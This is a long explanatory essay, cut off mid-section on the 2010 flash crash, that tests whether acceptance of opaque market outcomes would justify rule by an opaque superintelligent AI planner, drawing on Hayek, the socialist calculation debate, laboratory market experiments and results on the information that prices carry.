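# Markets, incomprehensible outcomes and the legitimacy of a superintelligent planner

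## What is the argument from markets to opaque rule?

In a market economy, prices and wages help determine what people can afford, which trades will support them and where they have to live to find work. Millions of separate decisions to buy, sell, hire and move produce these outcomes. Nobody designs them, and nobody can fully explain them. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) held that people should accept them anyway. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have compared markets with AI systems, whose outputs are also hard to trace to reasons. The precedent argument extends this comparison to government. It holds that people who accept market outcomes that no one comprehends have no ground to reject an AI ruler merely for being incomprehensible.

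A woman who has repaired looms in a textile mill for fifteen years can lose her trade without anyone deciding that it should end. Cotton becomes more expensive after a bad harvest, freight from another continent gets cheaper, shoppers move towards synthetic fabrics, and the mill's customers find a lower price elsewhere. The owner closes the mill, and within a few years the region's other owners close theirs too. An owner can truthfully tell her that orders fell, and a buyer can truthfully tell her that another supplier charged less. But neither can explain why all these changes combined to make her skill worthless in that year, and there is no office she can write to for the answer.

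Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) describes a very similar case, in which a highly trained man's skill suddenly loses its value because of an invention that benefits everyone else. This man can identify the cause of his loss more easily than the loom repairer can. Hayek granted that such an undeserved loss "offends our sense of justice", but he still opposed guaranteeing the man his old income. He argued that if wages stopped reflecting the usefulness of the work, they could not draw people from one trade to another, and some authority would have to order people to move. But he also thought that a society as rich as his own could assure everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing.

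*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) describes markets, bureaucracies and even democracy as vast systems "practicably incomprehensible to individual human intelligence", and observes that their alien side becomes visible to those who lose out, for instance when economic change puts them out of work. The loom repairer is therefore a better test of the argument than a contented shopper, who seldom has reason to ask how the market reached its results.

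### The premises

A central planner is one authority that decides how a whole economy uses its resources. In this argument, a superintelligent planner is a hypothetical central planner that is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution. Some writers use "superintelligence" more loosely. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Glen Weyl's view that it is "already all around us", in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. A forum post, *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, counts markets as superintelligent because they produce more goods and services than unorganized humans would. This looser usage makes the precedent argument too easy, because the market would already be an example of the thing whose acceptability is in doubt.

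With the term fixed, the argument has four steps:

1. People live under market outcomes that no one comprehends.
2. Most of them regard the arrangement as acceptable.
3. So incomprehensibility alone does not make an arrangement unacceptable.
4. So incomprehensibility alone does not disqualify a superintelligent planner.

The argument uses the market as a counterexample. People who reject the planner because it is opaque, meaning that those subject to it cannot trace its results to reasons or causes they understand, seem to rely on a general rule that no opaque arrangement is acceptable. If the market is opaque and acceptable, that rule is false. But the fact that people accept markets doesn't show that markets are acceptable, since people have put up with many things they should have refused. A defender of the argument can add the premise that people are right to accept markets, or can address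 the argument only to those who accept markets and ask them to be consistent. The second version is easier to defend, but it doesn't apply to anyone who rejects both the market and the planner.

The usual source for the claim that no one comprehends market outcomes is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When a raw material becomes scarce, he wrote, tens of thousands of people use less of it "without an order being issued", and perhaps only a handful know the cause. The people whom prices guide "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale quotes Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who called the invisible hand in today's markets "unredeemably opaque", and then asks whether this opacity is intrinsic to markets. His question matters because if someone maintains the opacity and could remove it, markets are a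 poor precedent for rule that nobody could make transparent.

The claim that most people find the arrangement acceptable has less support than one might expect. The published work closest to the precedent argument is Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Danzig treats all three as artificial intelligences and points to "widespread acceptance of opacity and unpredictability" in stock markets. He adds that nobody would need markets if they were predictable. Bloomberg's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It describes an opaque system that people allow to make major decisions while critics worry that no one can control it, then identifies the system as the US stock market.

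Danzig draws his evidence from everyday observation and the history of institutions, and some of it complicates the claim that people find markets acceptable. He distinguishes people by their role in relation to these systems. Users, who choose to employ a system for their own ends, mostly do not mind its opacity. Partners, who must combine its outputs with their own judgment, should tolerate little of it. Overseers, who must keep the system in order, have to fight it, and they get new powers to do so after public traumas. Danzig cites the creation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929 and the further rules that followed the crisis of 2008. The loom repairer is what Danzig calls a subject, someone whose wage the market determines whether or not she chose to deal with it. On his account, subjects take the system's inhumanity as a given, which is not the same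 as approving of it, and its opacity angers them less than its failure to take account of them as individuals. Danzig also reports that objections to markets as artificial and alienating faded as markets became familiar. This may explain why people now accept markets, but it cannot show that they are right to.

Some philosophers deny that the market deserves the acceptance it gets. *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall, 2025) discusses Waheed Hussain's book *Living with the Invisible Hand*. Hussain grants that markets coordinate production efficiently, but he calls them potentially "authoritarian" because they draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgment. A reader who agrees with him can reverse the precedent argument and conclude that if bypassing people's judgment would be wrong in a planner, it is already a fault in the market. The comparison between markets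 and planners does not by itself show which version of the argument is right.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

If the premises hold, a critic who accepts markets and objects to the planner only because it is opaque must find a further objection or give up that one. The argument doesn't affect any other objection to the planner.

The claim that opacity alone does not make an arrangement unacceptable means that opacity is not always decisive, though it may still count against an arrangement. Perhaps market opacity is a real drawback that people accept because they get something else in return, such as the freedom to choose an occupation. If a planner could not offer the same thing, the same opacity might be reason enough to refuse it. The market example therefore leaves open whether a planner's opacity would be outweighed.

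The strong conclusion is that the market's legitimacy passes to the planner, so people who accept the market should accept the planner too. Nothing in the four steps supports this. A patient who takes a drug whose mechanism no pharmacologist has worked out shows that she does not insist on knowing the mechanism, but she has not agreed to take every such drug. She takes this one because of its trials and her doctor's record. To reach the strong conclusion, a defender would have to identify what makes the market acceptable and then show that the planner has it too.

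The literature that compares AI to markets helps less with this argument than its titles suggest. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell and co-authors, compares AI models to Hayek's prices, which summarize "otherwise unfathomable economic relations". In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that language models, like markets and bureaucracies, compress a complex world into something people can handle. But they also hold that markets, bureaucracies and present AI all lack anything one could reasonably call intentions. That is open to dispute for present AI, but a superintelligent planner would be an agent that chooses outcomes for other people and has the power to impose them, so a comparison between things without intentions does not extend to it.

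### Two senses of legitimacy

Part of the strong conclusion's appeal comes from the word "legitimacy". For a ruler, legitimacy is the right to make and enforce binding decisions. For a market, it is the claim of the arrangement to be accepted by those who live under it. The same word can carry a reader from one to the other without any visible jump:

> The market is legitimate, although no one understands its results. Opacity is therefore compatible with legitimacy, so an opaque AI can be a legitimate ruler.

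The argument begins with an arrangement worth accepting and ends with a right to command. A market has no such right and needs none, because it issues no commands. Courts and police do enforce contracts and evict tenants, but they act for a state, whose right to rule must come from something other than market prices. A planner, by contrast, might assign the loom repairer to a job in another city, and it would need the right to make that decision binding on her.

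Writers who use the ruler's sense tend to ask more of opaque power than anyone asks of prices. In *New Draft*, a summary of his paper on the political value of explanations, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether power over them is legitimate, which they can do only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. Marwala (2026), in *Rational Opacity*, holds that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if no one can explain it, contest it or answer for it. If Lazar is right, even the argument's modest conclusion is doubtful. The market would refute the rule that no opaque *arrangement* is acceptable, but not the narrower rule that no opaque *ruler* is legitimate, because the market is not a ruler.

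Others reject the narrower rule as well. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) examines the philosopher John Danaher's opacity-based case against algocracy, government in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in public decisions. The paper argues that opacity can remove legitimacy, "but not simpliciter". It does so because opaque government leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. On this view, the modest conclusion holds for rulers too, for reasons unrelated to markets. The paper also questions whether algorithmic decision-makers are subject to those constraints in the relevant sense. Even if they are not, this only removes an objection to algorithmic rule, and a right to rule would still need a separate justification.

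### Where Hayek's account came from

Friedrich Hayek was a Viennese-born economist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, he spent six decades refining the idea of spontaneous order, a regular pattern that results from many people's actions but that no one designed. His examples include language and the market.

Hayek developed his account of prices during a dispute about socialism. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) tells the history of that dispute from the side of the Austrian economists who opposed planning. One of them, Ludwig von Mises, published an article in 1920 answering Otto Neurath, who had written in favour of a "natural economy". Mises argued that without private property in the means of production, nobody can buy and sell factories, machines or ore, so no prices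 form that reflect how scarce these things are. Without such prices, no one can work out which of the many technically possible ways of making something is worth its cost. The article appeared in English only in 1935, in a volume that Hayek edited.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find workable prices by watching its stocks of goods, and many economists of the 1930s thought he had won. Abba Lerner, also an economist on the socialist side, gave prices a central place too. In 1945 Hayek noted with some amusement that Lange had promised Mises a statue in the marble halls of the future Central Planning Board, and that Lerner had rediscovered Adam Smith.

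Hayek's 1945 essay shifted the dispute to whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan for themselves. He held that the answer depends on which makes fuller use of dispersed knowledge, the facts about resources that different people hold in pieces and often leave unspoken. His answer was the price system, in which market prices convey changes in scarcity to people who do not know their causes. Most participants do not understand the system they take part in, and Hayek used this against those who demanded conscious direction of the economy, because the system worked without it. He was defending markets against a planner, but the precedent argument ironically uses the same incomprehension as a reason to tolerate one.

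The dispute over planning continues. Boettke and colleagues note that the economist Robert Heilbroner, long a socialist, conceded in 1990 that "Mises was right", but that scholars have since reopened the debate, some citing the power of modern computers. *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Acemoglu 2023) suggests that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's case against planning, even if Hayek was right about decentralization.

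Whether the precedent argument succeeds depends on several questions that its four steps leave open. Is what no one comprehends in a market the same kind of thing that no one would comprehend in an AI's decisions? When Hayek asked people to accept forces they do not understand, did his reasons concern the lack of understanding or something else about those forces? Does it matter morally that nobody chose the loom repairer's loss? Could a planner do what prices do, and so produce comparable results for people to accept? If the market has a good claim to acceptance, which grounds for that claim would remain once a single planner replaced the many traders? Would more of them remain if the AI set only prices or general rules and left people to make their own choices?

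## How do prices coordinate what no one knows?

When the cotton harvest failed, the owner of the loom repairer's mill needed to know only how much more expensive cotton had become, not what the weather had been. Hayek's 1945 essay explains how so little information can be enough.

Hayek thought that the economic problem of a society is how to use knowledge that is dispersed among its members, none of whom has all of it. He argued that if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everybody's preferences, it could find the best use of the resources by logic alone, and that economists had already worked out the conditions this use must satisfy.

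### From local knowledge to a price

Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might be the best holders of scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One person knows of a machine that stands idle in the afternoons, another of a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. In the mill, the loom repairer knows which machines will run for another month on a worn part. She couldn't publish this as a general rule, and most of it will be out of date by next year. It is useful only if she makes, or helps make, the decisions that depend on it.

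Everyone could try to send what they know to a central office. Hayek objected that the office would have to receive this knowledge as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. Suppose a ministry records 400 tonnes of tin in the country's warehouses. The total includes tin beside a cannery, tin in a port that ice will close until April, and tin too impure for solder. Adding up the tonnes discards these differences, which may determine whether a factory can run on Monday.

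Totals also hide change. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that a steady flow of goods depends on constant small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. His point about statistics applies to summed or averaged data, so it doesn't by itself rule out a planning office that could somehow receive every detail.

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions, which puts local knowledge to use. But a cannery manager who knows her own machines and customers doesn't know whether someone on another continent now needs tin more urgently than she does. Almost any event in the world could affect how much tin she should use, and she can't follow them all.

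Hayek's answer was that she doesn't have to. The manager has no use for the events themselves. What matters to her is how much harder tin has become to get, compared with the other things she could use or make. A price expresses exactly this comparison. (Hayek added that even a single mind in charge of everything would need numerical indices of value for the same purpose.)

### The tin market in numbers

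In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears. He thought it very significant that the users of tin do not need to know which has happened. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose only canners and solder makers use tin. At a price of *p* thousand dollars a tonne, canners buy 60 − 2*p* tonnes and solder makers buy 60 − *p*. Canners respond more strongly to the price because many can switch to glass jars, while solder makers have fewer substitutes. Together they buy 120 − 3*p* tonnes. If 90 tonnes are available, they buy exactly that amount at $10,000 a tonne, with canners using 40 tonnes and solder makers 50.

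Now a mine fails and only 60 tonnes arrive. At the old price users still want 90, so some can't get enough and offer more, and sellers raise their prices. The price rises to 20, where users want only the 60 tonnes available. Canners cut their use by half, to 20 tonnes, and solder makers cut theirs by a fifth, to 40.

In the other version of the story, every mine keeps working and supply stays at 90 tonnes, but a new industry appears that will take 30 tonnes at any price. That leaves 60 tonnes for the old users. The price again rises to 20, and they again use 20 and 40 tonnes. The two events are alike only in how much tin they leave for the old users, who respond to both in the same way.

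An official who knew only that supply had fallen by a third might tell everyone to use a third less. Canners would then get 26.7 tonnes and solder makers 33.3. Solving each group's demand formula for price gives the value it puts on its last tonne. For canners this is (60 − 26.7) / 2, or about 16.7, and for solder makers it is 60 − 33.3, or about 26.7.

| Situation | Price | Canners use | Solder makers use | Value of last tonne to canners | Value of last tonne to solder makers |
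|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tonnes, no disruption | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| A mine fails, 60 tonnes left | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| A new industry takes 30 of 90 tonnes | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 tonnes, everyone cut by a third | none | 26.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

After the equal cut, a canner would give up a tonne for anything above $16,700 and a solder maker would pay up to $26,700 for it, so both would gain from a sale at $20,000. Further sales would benefit both sides until about 6.7 tonnes had changed hands, when each would have the amount it uses at a price of $20,000. The equal cut wastes tin on canning that solder makers need more, at least if willingness to pay measures need, even though it looks fair. To avoid the waste without a price, the official would have to know how easily each canner can switch to glass. He could ask, but every canner would have a reason to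 exaggerate the difficulty.

The effect also spreads beyond tin. Canners who switch to glass push up the price of jars, which leads some jam makers to look for another container. Hayek described the effect reaching the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes and the things people make from all of them.

The formulas make this look easier than it is, because whoever wrote them already knows how both industries will respond to any price. Hayek said nobody has that knowledge. He argued against the economist Joseph Schumpeter that showing that the right answer follows from all the facts taken together does not explain how people who each know a few of the facts arrive at it. In the tin example, the formulas give a price of 20 but don't explain how people in the market would discover it.

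### Do real traders find the price?

Textbooks often fill this gap with an auctioneer, a device from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. The auctioneer calls out prices, everyone reports how much they would buy or sell, and no one trades until the amounts match. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, calls this a fiction that economists rarely observe in practice. Experiments offer a better test because the experimenter can set up a market where only he knows the demand and supply.

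Experimenters usually give each buyer a private value for a unit of an unnamed good and each seller a private cost. A buyer with a value of $100 who pays $80 keeps the $20 difference, and a seller keeps whatever she is paid above her cost. The experimenter can calculate the largest possible total gain, and the share of it that the traders actually make is the market's allocative efficiency.

As Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, the economist Edward Chamberlin ran an early market experiment in 1948. Buyers and sellers met at random and bargained in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders missed part of the possible gains. Vernon Smith, who had taken part in one of Chamberlin's sessions, used a double auction instead in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). Any buyer could announce a bid and any seller an asking price,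 everyone could see the offers and completed trades, and the market ran for several rounds. Prices quickly approached the level at which supply equals demand, and the traders made nearly all the theoretically available gains.

In 1989 six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded through linked computers in a class that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University. One seller saw on her screen that her first unit would cost $34 and her second $46. She could also see the bids, asks and past prices, but not anybody else's costs or values. Supply and demand crossed between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties.

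Smith later turned Hayek's account into a testable claim, which he named the "Hayek hypothesis" in *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982). Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht restate it in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* as the claim that people can realize the gains from trade even when information is scattered among them, nobody directs the market, and traders set prices themselves. Smith contrasted it with two rival explanations of why markets work, one requiring so many traders that none can affect the price, and the other requiring traders to know supply and demand in advance. Laboratory markets usually meet neither condition, because they have only a dozen or so traders, who know only their own values or costs. Smith reviewed the laboratory evidence, found that such markets performed well anyway, and asked whether markets outside the laboratory would do the same.

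Al-Ubaydli and colleagues address that question using experiments that the economist John List ran at sports memorabilia conventions. List recruited twelve dealers as sellers and twelve collectors as buyers, and had them bargain at the dealers' tables over a standard good with values and costs that he assigned. The best outcome required seven buyers and seven sellers to trade. None of the traders knew this, and there was no central auction. They still achieved 90% of the possible gains on average, and 95% in the last three of the five rounds. Children under thirteen achieved 69%, although those who already traded cards regularly reached 89%. Experience seems to help, but not always. In a small follow-up with one session per combination, the market with experienced people on both sides did worst, at 82%.

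These results are good evidence that people can find a price that none of them could have calculated. They are weaker evidence for Hayek's larger claim that people partly discover what a thing is worth to them by competing for it, because the experimenters gave participants their values on a card. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also point out that Hayek mainly wanted to compare markets with government-run exchange, which these experiments did not include. Even 95% efficiency in a market therefore doesn't show how well a planner would have done.

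### How much do the traders need to understand?

Sunder's students had trouble turning their trading strategies into computer programs and challenged him to write one. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller's program asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory, could not learn and were not designed to maximize profit. Their only restriction was that they could not propose a price at which they would lose money.

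Twelve copies of this program, trading by the rules of the students' double auction, achieved about 99% efficiency, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder assumed their software was faulty and spent months looking for the error. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result, which they published in 1993 under the name "zero-intelligence" trading. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the published comparison, which covered five patterns of supply and demand and also included random traders that *could* make losing trades. Those traders' prices did not converge, and their markets were less efficient.

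A small example in Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, shows that avoiding losses cannot be the whole explanation. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers who value the good most trade with the three cheapest sellers, which yields (10 + 8 + 6) − (5 + 3 + 1) = 15. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, the total gain is only 5, even though nobody loses money.

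The rules of the auction make this bad pairing unlikely. A buyer who values the good at 10 bids at random between 0 and 10, while one who values it at 2 bids at random between 0 and 2. The highest bid takes priority, so the buyer who values the good more usually trades first. Sellers with low costs usually trade first for the same reason. Sunder reports the effect of individual rules in a simplified model with one worthwhile trade and many would-be traders who ought to stay out. If goods go to people at random, efficiency can fall close to zero. If bids are binding and the best price has priority, expected efficiency is at least 75%. Letting both buyers and sellers name prices raises the minimum to 81%.

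Gode and Sunder concluded that these markets are efficient mainly because of their rules, and that the traders' motives and intelligence matter much less. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this. Gode and Sunder had described the ban on losing trades as a budget limit that the market imposes, but no real exchange could enforce it without knowing what the good is worth to each buyer. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her. So the ban is a minimal form of rationality in the trader, and since efficiency drops without it, the rules alone don't explain the efficiency. Tubaro likewise argues that the programs have more than zero intelligence.

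Gjerstad and Shachat are right about where the restriction belongs, but their point does little to weaken Hayek's argument. A trader who knows what a thing is worth to her and refuses to pay more is using exactly the local knowledge that Hayek wanted left with her. She still doesn't need to understand the market as a whole. The trading rules also matter on either view. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats the simulation and finds that its success depends crucially on a small, previously unnoticed feature of the trading procedure.

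Gjerstad and Shachat's other, more damaging criticism is that random trading produces erratic prices. In a typical round, prices had a standard deviation of 8.53, against 1.70 among human traders. They compare this to a grain exchange where wheat sells for $624 just after opening, $371 ten minutes later and $736 after that. Such a market may get the goods to the right people in the room, but its prices would be nearly useless to a baker outside who wanted to know whether wheat had become scarce. Hayek's account needs prices that inform people elsewhere, and to produce those, traders apparently have to notice past prices and adjust to them. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, tested this by removing the features of the market that help random traders. Human traders still converged on the equilibrium price, but random traders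 did not.

### How little information can prices carry?

Hayek called the price system's "economy of knowledge" its most significant feature, but he gave no measure of it. Later economists measured it by counting how many numbers people must exchange to be sure that no rearrangement could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

Suppose someone posts a list of prices and a proposed trade for each person. Each person privately checks whether their trade is the best one they can afford at those prices, and answers yes or no. If everyone answers yes and the trades balance, the allocation is efficient. With *N* people and *L* goods, the prices and trades together take *N* × (*L* − 1) numbers, because one good can serve as money. For 1,000 people and 50 goods, that is 49,000 numbers, of which only 49 are prices. Nobody has to describe their preferences, which could take far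 more numbers.

Economists already knew that no procedure could reach an efficient result with fewer numbers than the competitive market uses. James Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that the market is the only procedure that needs so few numbers, gives an efficient result and leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without trading.

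His proof covers the exchange of existing goods, not their production. It assumes that goods are divisible, that people prefer balanced combinations to extremes, and that nobody cares what others consume. A technical condition also prevents anyone from understating the count by packing several numbers into one. The proof concerns the information needed to *confirm* that a set of prices works, so it doesn't explain how people find those prices. It also doesn't show that people will report their preferences honestly, and Sunder notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz had found in 1972 that they can have an incentive to misreport them.

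In *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*, Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal (2006) dropped the assumption that goods are divisible. They showed that any procedure guaranteed to find the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if no one set out to calculate them. This gives Hayek some support, though unlike familiar market prices, these may differ from person to person and apply to whole bundles of goods instead of single items.

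A landing slot in one city may be worthless to an airline unless it also gets a slot in another, so no list of prices for single slots can express what the airline wants. Thirty items can form 2³⁰ − 1 possible bundles, more than a billion. Nisan and Segal proved that in the worst case, even with only two bidders, an efficient procedure needs a price for every bundle. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything to one bidder as a single lot can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. Their result assumes that bidders care only about what they get themselves and may value bundles in any way, as long as extra items never make a bundle worth less. When people's wants are simpler, much less communication can be enough.

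Together, the theorems support Hayek for goods like tin, which people can buy in slightly larger or smaller amounts. When the value of one good depends heavily on having another, a short list of prices may not carry enough information.

### Where the mechanism fails

Hayek claimed only that people who respond to prices "move in the right direction", and he admitted that prices do their job less well as they become more rigid. Suppose a law holds the price of tin at 10 after the mine has failed. Users still want 90 tonnes, but there are only 60. If the canners buy first and take their usual 40, the solder makers get 20, and their last tonne is worth 40 to them while the canners' is worth 10. That is a far worse result than the official's equal cut. Some adjustment would still happen because, as Hayek noted, other terms of a contract can change when the quoted price cannot, so a seller might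 favour customers who pay early. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, when a price can't rise, buyers can't signal to producers that more supply would sell.

A price can also move freely and still omit a cost. If refining a tonne of tin poisons a river and kills $12,000 worth of fish, the loss falls on fishermen who are not party to the sale. Economists call this an external cost. With 90 tonnes on the market, the price is $10,000 a tonne, and the buyers of the last six tonnes value them at between $10,000 and $12,000 a tonne. Those six tonnes do more damage than they are worth, even if refining has no other cost. A charge of $12,000 a tonne would cut the use of tin to 84 tonnes, but unless the fishermen can bargain with the refiner, somebody outside the market has to estimate the damage and collect the charge.

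Monopoly exposes a weakness in the tin example. Suppose one firm owns all 90 tonnes and has already paid to mine them. If it sells everything at $10 a kilogram, it earns $900,000. If it sells only 60 tonnes at $20 a kilogram, it earns $1.2 million, the most it can get from these buyers, and 30 tonnes stay in the warehouse. Canners and solder makers see the higher price and cut back exactly as they did when the mine failed. Hayek thought it an advantage that buyers don't need to know why a price is high. But here the owner created the shortage, and the buyers can't tell that from the price.

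A few competitors may be enough to prevent this. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a theorem on which two active buyers and two active sellers can produce the competitive result, though it assumes the traders are fully informed. Competitors can also collude, and then better price information may make things worse, because it lets them check whether anyone is breaking the agreement. In one of the memorabilia experiments, four sellers could meet privately before trading. Efficiency was 86% when the experimenters announced every sale price accurately and 91% when they added a random error to the announcements. The difference was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when the buyers were experienced.

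Tin users buy tin to use it, so each has an independent idea of what it is worth. When people buy an asset to resell it, its worth to them depends on what others will pay later. Ladley describes laboratory markets for an asset that pays a dividend each period and that the experimenter buys back at a fixed price at the end. The asset's value falls steadily as fewer dividends remain. Prices frequently rise above that value early on and then crash below it.

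Prices can go wrong when people copy each other for sensible reasons. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report a game in which players take turns guessing which of two states is true. Each has a private clue and can see all the earlier guesses. Once enough people have guessed the same way, it is rational for the next player to ignore her own clue and follow them, and after that the guesses add no new information. Whole groups settled on the wrong answer in only 3.3% of cases, and professional traders from Chicago did so less than half as often as students. That is reassuring for this game, but investors usually lack the clear probabilities these players had.

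In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) found that prices cannot fully reflect information that costs money to gather, even if everyone trades sensibly. Suppose a tin trader can pay an engineer $5,000 to find out whether a mine is about to fail. If the price of tin immediately reflected everything the engineer learned, other traders could infer the news from the price for free, and the trader who had paid would be $5,000 worse off than they were. Nobody would then pay, so the price would contain no news about the mine, and hiring the engineer would become profitable again.

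In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the market settles between these extremes. Random changes in supply make the price hard to interpret, so it reveals only part of what informed traders know, and they gain just enough from the rest to cover the cost of their information. Hayek assumed that a few people would learn of a change directly and that their trades would pass the news on. People will pay to be among those few only if the others trade for a while at prices that do not yet fully reflect the news.

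## In what sense does no one comprehend market outcomes?

People who call a market outcome incomprehensible may mean that a participant does not know why a price moved, that nobody can survey all the causes together, that nobody could have predicted the outcome in detail, or that the outcome has no reason because no one chose it. The precedent argument conflates these four meanings, although they have different remedies and not all of them would apply to the outcomes of a superintelligent planner.

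### Four things that may be missing

A driver who finds that petrol costs more than last week seldom knows whether drilling has become more expensive or political unrest has cut off a supply, two causes mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But she could easily find out by asking an oil trader, who could explain the rise in a minute.

Asking around would help the loom repairer less. A farmer, a shipping clerk and a shop manager could each explain one step towards the closing of the mill, but nobody can put all the steps together. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek said the facts that determine prices and wages cannot all be known to the scientific observer "or to any other single brain". He credited the same insight to the Spanish schoolmen of the sixteenth century, who held that the "mathematical price" of a good depended on so many circumstances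 that only God could know it.

Explaining an outcome and predicting it in detail are separate abilities. No cotton merchant, however well she knows the trade, can say what a bale will cost at noon next Tuesday. A seismologist can explain an earthquake that she could not have predicted, and a sailor with a tide table can predict high water without knowing what causes it.

The loom repairer may also ask why she lost her trade and the bus driver next door did not. If her employer had dismissed her to make room for his nephew, there would be a reason, and she could call it a bad one. The fall in the value of her skill has causes, but nobody decided on it, so there is no such reason. Even someone who knew every fact about the economy could only tell her exactly how the loss came about.

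### Patterns without particulars

Hayek thought economists could predict some things about markets, but less than people wanted. He argued in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), and again in his Nobel lecture, that a theory of a complex system can predict the pattern that will form but not the particular events that make it up.

His example in the lecture is a ball game between a few players of about equal skill. If we knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. We can't find these things out, so we can't predict it, even if we understand perfectly well how each of them would affect the play. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognize which one this is and know what kinds of moves to expect. In the same way, an economist can predict that a legal limit on the price of tin will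 leave some canners short after a mine fails, but not which ones.

Averages can sometimes make up for a lack of individual facts. An insurer can estimate how many of its 100,000 customers will die next year without examining any of them. Hayek borrowed a distinction from the scientist Warren Weaver to explain why this doesn't work for a market. Frequencies are enough in cases of "unorganized complexity", but in "organized complexity" the result also depends on how the individual parts are connected. If the loom repairer knows only that 3% of firms will fail next year, she can't tell whether her mill will close, because that depends on whether the mill's own customers are among them. The 1964 essay similarly argues that we learn little from statistics on computers' behaviour unless we also know the programs they run.

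Faster calculation would not remove this limit. Hayek said in 1974 that modern computers could easily put the data into the equations, and that the difficulty was finding the data. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this the data problem and argues that Hayek's method also implies a theory problem. A model of a complex system may leave so much unspecified that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. If Scheall is right, a planner that could observe everything would still need a better theory of the economy than economists now have.

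Hayek insisted that predictions can turn out false even if they only describe patterns. He blamed unemployment mainly on wages and prices that no longer matched the demand for labour in different trades, and he accepted that this theory would be false if a general rise in wages, with a constant supply of money, did not cause unemployment. But he also admitted that nobody could measure how far actual wages were from the right ones, or test statistically whether the gap caused unemployment. He still presented the theory as the correct explanation of the unemployment of his day, with more confidence than his own account of the evidence allows.

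What counts as a pattern and what counts as a particular also changes. Moldoveanu, introducing a reprint of the 1964 essay, compares it with chaos theory, in which tiny initial differences lead to very different results. Nobody can predict where a chaotic system will be in the distant future, but a theory may let us predict quite precisely the conditions under which the system becomes chaotic, and an experimenter can check that prediction.

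People in a market can therefore understand much of it. They can read its rules, such as the law of contract or the rulebook of an exchange. They usually know their own reasons for a trade. The loom repairer took her job because it paid better than the bakery, and the mill owner bought foreign cotton because it was cheaper. Afterwards, people can often partly explain an outcome, though hindsight makes their explanations look more complete than they are. How much they can explain depends on what records people keep and who may see them.

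### Half an hour in May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. Investigators had unusually good evidence, including a record of individual trades in the contract where the official account of the crash begins.

Prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The fund company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

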